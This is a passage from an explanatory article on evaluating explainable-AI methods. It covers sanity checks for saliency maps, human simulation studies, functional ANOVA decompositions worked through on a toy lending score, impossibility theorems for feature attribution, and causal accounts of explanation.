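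Researchers can also test metrics on models whose correct explanations are already known. Selbæk and Hammer cite a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several widely used fidelity metrics failed to recover the correct values even for transparent models.

This kind of test is useful to a developer who is worried about a particular fault, such as reliance on a watermark or a message header. An explanation method's success at finding a planted word is much weaker evidence that it will find faults nobody thought to plant, especially those that involve several features at once.

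### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

If a method gives the same explanation for a trained network and for one with random weights, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced two checks based on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. The explanation should change in both cases. According to Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients and integrated gradients passed both checks, but guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that was popular for images, failed both.

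Passing a check doesn't show that an explanation is right. Suppose a method split the gap between the applicant's score and the average equally, giving −10/3 each to income, contract and postcode. It would pass the first check, because its numbers would change whenever new weights changed her score, but you couldn't tell from them which feature mattered.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem extends to methods that look inside networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

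Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights and passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still predict, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. The classifier's success showed that this information was present, but not that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

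One proposed test is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and accept a finding only if the trained network's result clearly exceeds theirs. For one kind of classifier, this comparison removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar", since several incompatible explanations may pass it. It still lets a developer or scientist reject a method with little effort before spending time on its results.

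### Can people predict the model?

Unlike these tests, a human simulation study involves people. It measures whether those who see explanations get better at predicting what a model will do.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 predictions of a model's output from students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward version of the test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual version, students saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for a changed version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's right and wrong answers so that knowing the correct answer didn't help students predict the model's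 output.

Without explanations, students answered correctly about 71% of the time on a table of personal data used to predict income, and 63% on film reviews. LIME raised accuracy on the table by 11 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, but by only 1 point on reviews. Explanations based on similar known cases raised accuracy in the counterfactual version of the test by nearly 10 points. The other methods showed no clear benefit. But Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so chance could easily have produced one of the two positive results.

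Anchors added 5 points on the tabular data, which could also be chance. They had looked much better in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, where students could skip cases they were unsure about. An anchor may not help with a changed case because its rule may no longer apply. For example, the model rated the review "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". When the researchers replaced that word, the rule no longer applied, so it didn't help students predict that the rating would turn negative.

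The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings didn't predict whether they answered correctly. A company that asks customers whether an explanation was helpful may therefore learn little about whether they understood it.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A highlight marked that stretch, but in three of the four groups it was partly in the wrong place. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

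| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the highlights' accuracy from 100% to 70% lowered participants' prediction accuracy by 15 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 22). The study was too small to show whether 85% was worse than 100%. It ruled out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, so improving a method from 55% to 70% would have helped these participants very little. Even with perfect highlights, many participants predicted at close to chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule. The exact percentages probably won't apply to other kinds of error, because the study tested only highlights that had been moved sideways.

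People can also follow a misleading explanation faithfully. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares people's answers about changed cases with both the AI's output and the output the explanation implied. For one way of reasoning from feature weights, the answers matched the explanation's implied output about 71% of the time but the AI's output about 45% of the time.

Because such studies are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, in which case its success doesn't show whether the explanation helped. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues had a language model rate explanations for clarity, usefulness and other qualities. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69, but Hase and Bansal's results suggest that even human ratings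 are a poor guide to what people have understood.

Predicting a model's output is closer to a developer's task than to a loan applicant's. Sarpong and Commey note that tests with real users doing real tasks are rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions. A lender could run such a test by giving refused applicants different explanations and counting how many people with each one notice a wrong entry in their file.

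## Could a single formula answer every question?

The best argument for a single formula is that a program can calculate partial dependence, ICE curves and Shapley values from one list of parts. Selbæk and Hammer trace the idea to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Ilya Sobol later used it to study which inputs a model's output is sensitive to.

### Taking a model apart

A functional decomposition, also called functional ANOVA, writes a model as a constant, plus a part for each feature, plus a part for each pair of features, and so on:

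f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + … + f₁₂(x1, x2) + …

The constant is the average prediction. To find the part for any group of features, a program takes two steps:

1. Keep the group's features at given values, fill in the others from the population, and average the predictions.
2. Subtract the constant and the parts for all smaller groups within this one.

The average lending score is 50. Fixing income changes the average to 60 or 40, so the income part is 10·x1. Fixing contract leaves the average at 50, so the contract part is zero. Fixing both gives the exact score, and subtracting 50 and 10·x1 leaves 20·x1·x2 as their joint part. Every part that involves postcode is zero.

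These three parts are the terms of the lender's own formula, but they stay the same however the lender writes it, including in the two versions with absolute values. The decomposition therefore removes the ambiguity that made the formula a poor explanation.

For the refused applicant, the parts are 50 + 10 − 20 = 40. Explanation methods differ in what they do with the −20 when they report on her income:

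- Partial dependence leaves it out, which gives +10.
- The Shapley value assigns half of it to income, which gives 10 − 10 = 0.
- Her ICE curve keeps it whole, which gives 10 − 20 = −10. The curve falls from 60 to 40 as income rises, so at a high income it is 10 points below its own average.

Even the local linear fit follows the pattern in this model. Its income coefficient was 10 − 20m, where m rises from 0 for the widest neighbourhood to 1 for the narrowest, so the neighbourhood's width determines how much of the interaction the fit includes.

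The same parts produce the importance scores for the whole population. The variance of 10·x1 is 100 and that of 20·x1·x2 is 400, for a total of 500. SAGE gave income 300, which is 100 plus half of 400, and gave contract the remaining 200. Permutation importance gave income 1,000, which is twice 500, and contract 800, which is twice 400. These values are doubled because shuffling compares each model score with another random score instead of an average.

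### The best summary without interactions

Someone who reads one partial dependence curve per feature and adds up the readings is using the rule 50 + 10·x1. No other additive rule comes closer to the lending scores. The remainder, 20·x1·x2, averages zero for each income, each contract and each district, so no function of a single feature can help predict it. Replacing the 10 with 12, for example, raises the mean squared error from 400 to 404. The rule accounts for 100 of the 500 points of variance, or 20%.

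Selbæk and Hammer prove this in general. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves has the smallest mean squared error of any additive function. The variance it misses comes from interactions, so no additive explanation could recover it. They add that explaining a black box with one curve per feature loses the same information as fitting an additive model instead.

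The proof fails when features are dependent. In the model x1·x2 from the discussion of accumulated local effects, when the two features have a correlation of 0.5, both partial dependence curves are flat, so their sum accounts for none of the variance. But the additive rule 0.4·(x1² + x2²) − 0.3 accounts for 64% of it, because the product of two similar numbers is close to their squares. On Selbæk and Hammer's real datasets, 48% of the results for methods other than partial dependence exceeded the upper limit that would apply if the features were independent.

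They use this failure to check whether the features are dependent. If the features are independent, rescaling the curves by regression cannot improve the fit, apart from sampling noise. A clear improvement on new data therefore suggests dependence, though it can also mean that the method shrinks its curves, as LIME does.

### Four choices inside one framework

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use the decomposition to organise a wide range of methods. To select one, a user answers four questions:

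1. Should the explanation cover one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
2. Should it report on single features, groups of features or interactions?
3. Should the missing features take baseline values, marginal averages or conditional averages?
4. Should it leave out interactions with other features, share them or count them in full?

General behaviour can mean how much the predictions vary or how accurate they are, so each of the four questions has three possible answers, which gives 81 combinations. This is a unified theory of explanations, but it returns a number only after someone has answered all four questions. Fumagalli and colleagues say that it excludes counterfactuals and only partly covers LIME, which depends on distances between cases.

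One of their experiments shows how much the last choice can matter. A language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" lowered the rating when counted by itself and raised it when counted with a share of its interactions, because it had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Both results are correct, but only the second reflects what "but" does in this sentence.

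### What dependence does to the parts

When features are dependent, marginal and conditional averaging produce different parts. Marginal averaging leaves the lending model's three parts unchanged. Conditional averaging keeps the constant of 50 but gives six other parts:

| Features | Part | Value for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10·x1 | +10 |
| Postcode | 8·x3 | +8 |
| Income and contract | 20·x1·x2 | −20 |
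| Income and postcode | −8·x3 | −8 |
| Contract and postcode | 16·x2·x3 | −16 |
| All three | −16·x2·x3 | +16 |

The terms with postcode cancel, so the score is still 40. Sharing each part equally among its features gives income 10 − 20/2 − 8/2 + 16/3 = 4/3, which is its conditional Shapley value. The variance of the scores is 500, but the variances of these parts add up to 1,140, so we can no longer read them as shares of a total. Fumagalli and colleagues trace such discrepancies to correlations between the parts.

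Marginal averaging can also give strange results. If the model were 20·x1·x3, the average score would be 16, because income and postcode usually match. Fixing income and drawing postcodes from the whole population would give an average of 0. The income part would therefore be −16 for everybody, whatever their income.

In 2007, the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalised decomposition that requires each part to be uncorrelated with anything a smaller group of its own features could express. Different parts may still be correlated with each other. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that all parts are uncorrelated with each other when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise. For 20·x1·x3, Hooker's decomposition gives a constant of 16, an interaction of 20·x1·x3 − 16 and no separate income part. For the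 lending model, it gives the original three parts.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two fairly mild conditions, one of which rules out features perfectly determined by others. Two recent papers make the generalised version easier to calculate. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the task to estimating coefficients when the features are continuous and stay within fixed limits. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) covers categorical features and builds Shapley values from the decomposition's parts.

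This work strengthens the case for a single formula by giving a principled list of parts even for dependent features. But the full list can be far too long to read, and it is only another way of writing the model. Someone still has to decide what to leave out and which output to break into parts. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the lender's decision is 0.5 + 0.5·x1·x2. It has no one-feature parts, and no additive summary accounts for any of its variance.

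### Five answers about one income

The methods have given five different answers about the refused applicant's high income:

| Answer | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | Partial dependence | If everyone had a high income, how far would the average score be from 50? |
| −10 | ICE curve | With her contract fixed, how far is her score from its average over all applicants' incomes? |
| 0 | Marginal Shapley value | What is income's share of the gap between 40 and 50, if we fill in unknown details from all applicants? |
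| 4/3 | Conditional Shapley value | What is that share if we infer unknown details from the known ones? |
| −10 to +10 | Local linear surrogate | What is the slope for income in the best linear fit, for a given width of neighbourhood? |

These numbers are all correct, and none is an estimate of another, so their average would not answer any question. If the applicant wants to know how a low income would have changed her score, she needs another number, +20.

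Most of the disagreement comes from the interaction. Among temporary workers alone, the score is 50 − 10·x1, so partial dependence, ICE curves and marginal Shapley values all give −10 for a high income. Conditional Shapley values would still differ, because they would assign some of income's share to postcode. Herbinger and colleagues built GRANITE on the functional decomposition to look for regions where explanations agree.

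### When attributions are no better than a coin

Using a method that answers one question to infer the answer to another can fail badly, as Blair Bilodeau and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average, and linear means that each feature is scored on its own when the model has no interactions.

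If a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant a score of 60 against an average of 50. Near her income, the first model's scores rise with income and the second's fall. Income gets an attribution of +10 in both, so even in this simple case the attribution cannot show her whether earning more would raise her score.

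The theorem extends this to any number of features. A user sees an attribution and has to decide between two ways the output might respond to a feature near the case, such as rising or falling. Whatever rule the user follows, the guaranteed chances of recognising a rising model and of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

The proof relies on three assumptions. The feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the case, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that more than a few discrete values would also do. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either of the two local behaviours with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can. The proof works by adjusting those pieces until both models get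 the same attribution.

This is a worst-case result. It does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and it does not cover the lending model, whose features have only two values. It also does not rule out gradients, which identify whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. But the problem also occurs outside rare, contrived models. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and given a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 gets the sign of the slope wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

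Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

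People do make inferences that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and running the model on many changed inputs, which answers the user's question but takes a lot of computation. For ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a specified sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

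### No simple model fits everywhere

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem, described earlier for local approximations, sets a different limit. The limit depends on the distance between the model and the class of simple models, measured as the smallest worst-case error any simple model could achieve.

For the lending model, this distance is 20 points. The model adds 40 points for a permanent contract when the applicant's income is high and subtracts 40 when it is low, a difference of 80. An additive rule has to add the same number of points at either income, so the sizes of its errors on the four scores must total at least 80, and at least one error must be 20 points or more. Partial dependence reaches this minimum because it is wrong by 20 for everyone.

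The theorem does not apply when the distance is zero. If the simple model could include a product of income and contract, it could fit perfectly everywhere, but it would then be the lender's own model. Han and colleagues suggest using this case to choose between methods, since a good method should be able to recover a black box that already belongs to the simple class. For linear models with continuous features, gradients and SmoothGrad recover the weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients recover each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

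Their experiments also show that a test can favour the methods it resembles. On a neural network that predicts life expectancy, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients were best at finding unimportant features when the test replaced those features with zero. When the test added small random changes instead, gradients and SmoothGrad were best.

Rankings have a related limit when several models predict equally well. If postcode matched income for every applicant, the lender could replace income with postcode throughout its formula without changing anyone's score. A ranking that reflects the formula would put income above postcode for the original model and below it for the new one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to the models, stable across them and complete when features are correlated in this way. Declaring a tie avoids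 the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete.

### Is the causal model the one true explanation?

Biecek and Samek consider it a fallacy to search for a single best method or to believe that every model has one "true explanation" for methods to approximate. Amir-Hossein Karimi, a co-author of the work on recourse discussed earlier, argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) that a ground truth does exist and that researchers have neglected it. He identifies this truth as the causal model of the relevant system, which consists of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes and the probabilities of outside influences.

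Karimi sorts the field's questions into six. Two are about data: what explains its distribution, and which factors generate it. Two are about the model: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about decisions: why the model made this one, and why a different input would have changed it. He then offers two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely if it has no loops and no unmeasured common causes. The second is that the true model is necessary, because any causal model that differs from it gets at least one question wrong.

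Much of this follows from how he sets up the problem. He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true causal model predicts, so sufficiency follows almost immediately. For necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A wrong model must therefore give at least one wrong answer, but this does not show that every question requires the whole causal model. For example, a regulator can find out whether changing the postcode alters a score without knowing why people live where they do.

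Karimi replies that the definition is not a tautology, because it sets a target. He compares it to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers rarely have but can still try to approach. This is a reasonable defence of the theorems as an ideal, but it does not follow that the ideal gives a single explanation.

The lending example can test that, because we can specify its causal model completely. Suppose chance determines income and contract independently, and income influences where people live, so that postcode matches income 90% of the time. The formula turns these facts into a score. Even with the whole system known, all five answers in the table remain correct. We can compute all five from the causal model, but it doesn't determine which one the applicant wants when she asks how much her income mattered.

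Joshi and colleagues also want explanations to rest on causal reasoning. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which separates what goes together in the data, what happens on average after a change, and what would have happened in a particular case. High earners score 20 points more than low earners on average, and changing everyone's income from low to high would also raise the average score by 20. But for the refused applicant, having a high income instead of a low one lowered the score by 20. The average difference between postcodes is 16 points, but changing the postcode would affect neither the average score nor this applicant's.

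Some questions still require causal knowledge, such as whether taking a permanent job would also lower the applicant's income. Karimi accepts that how much causal knowledge people need depends on their purpose, and that explanations based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases. He also says that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone, so even two people with perfect causal knowledge might describe the same system in different terms.
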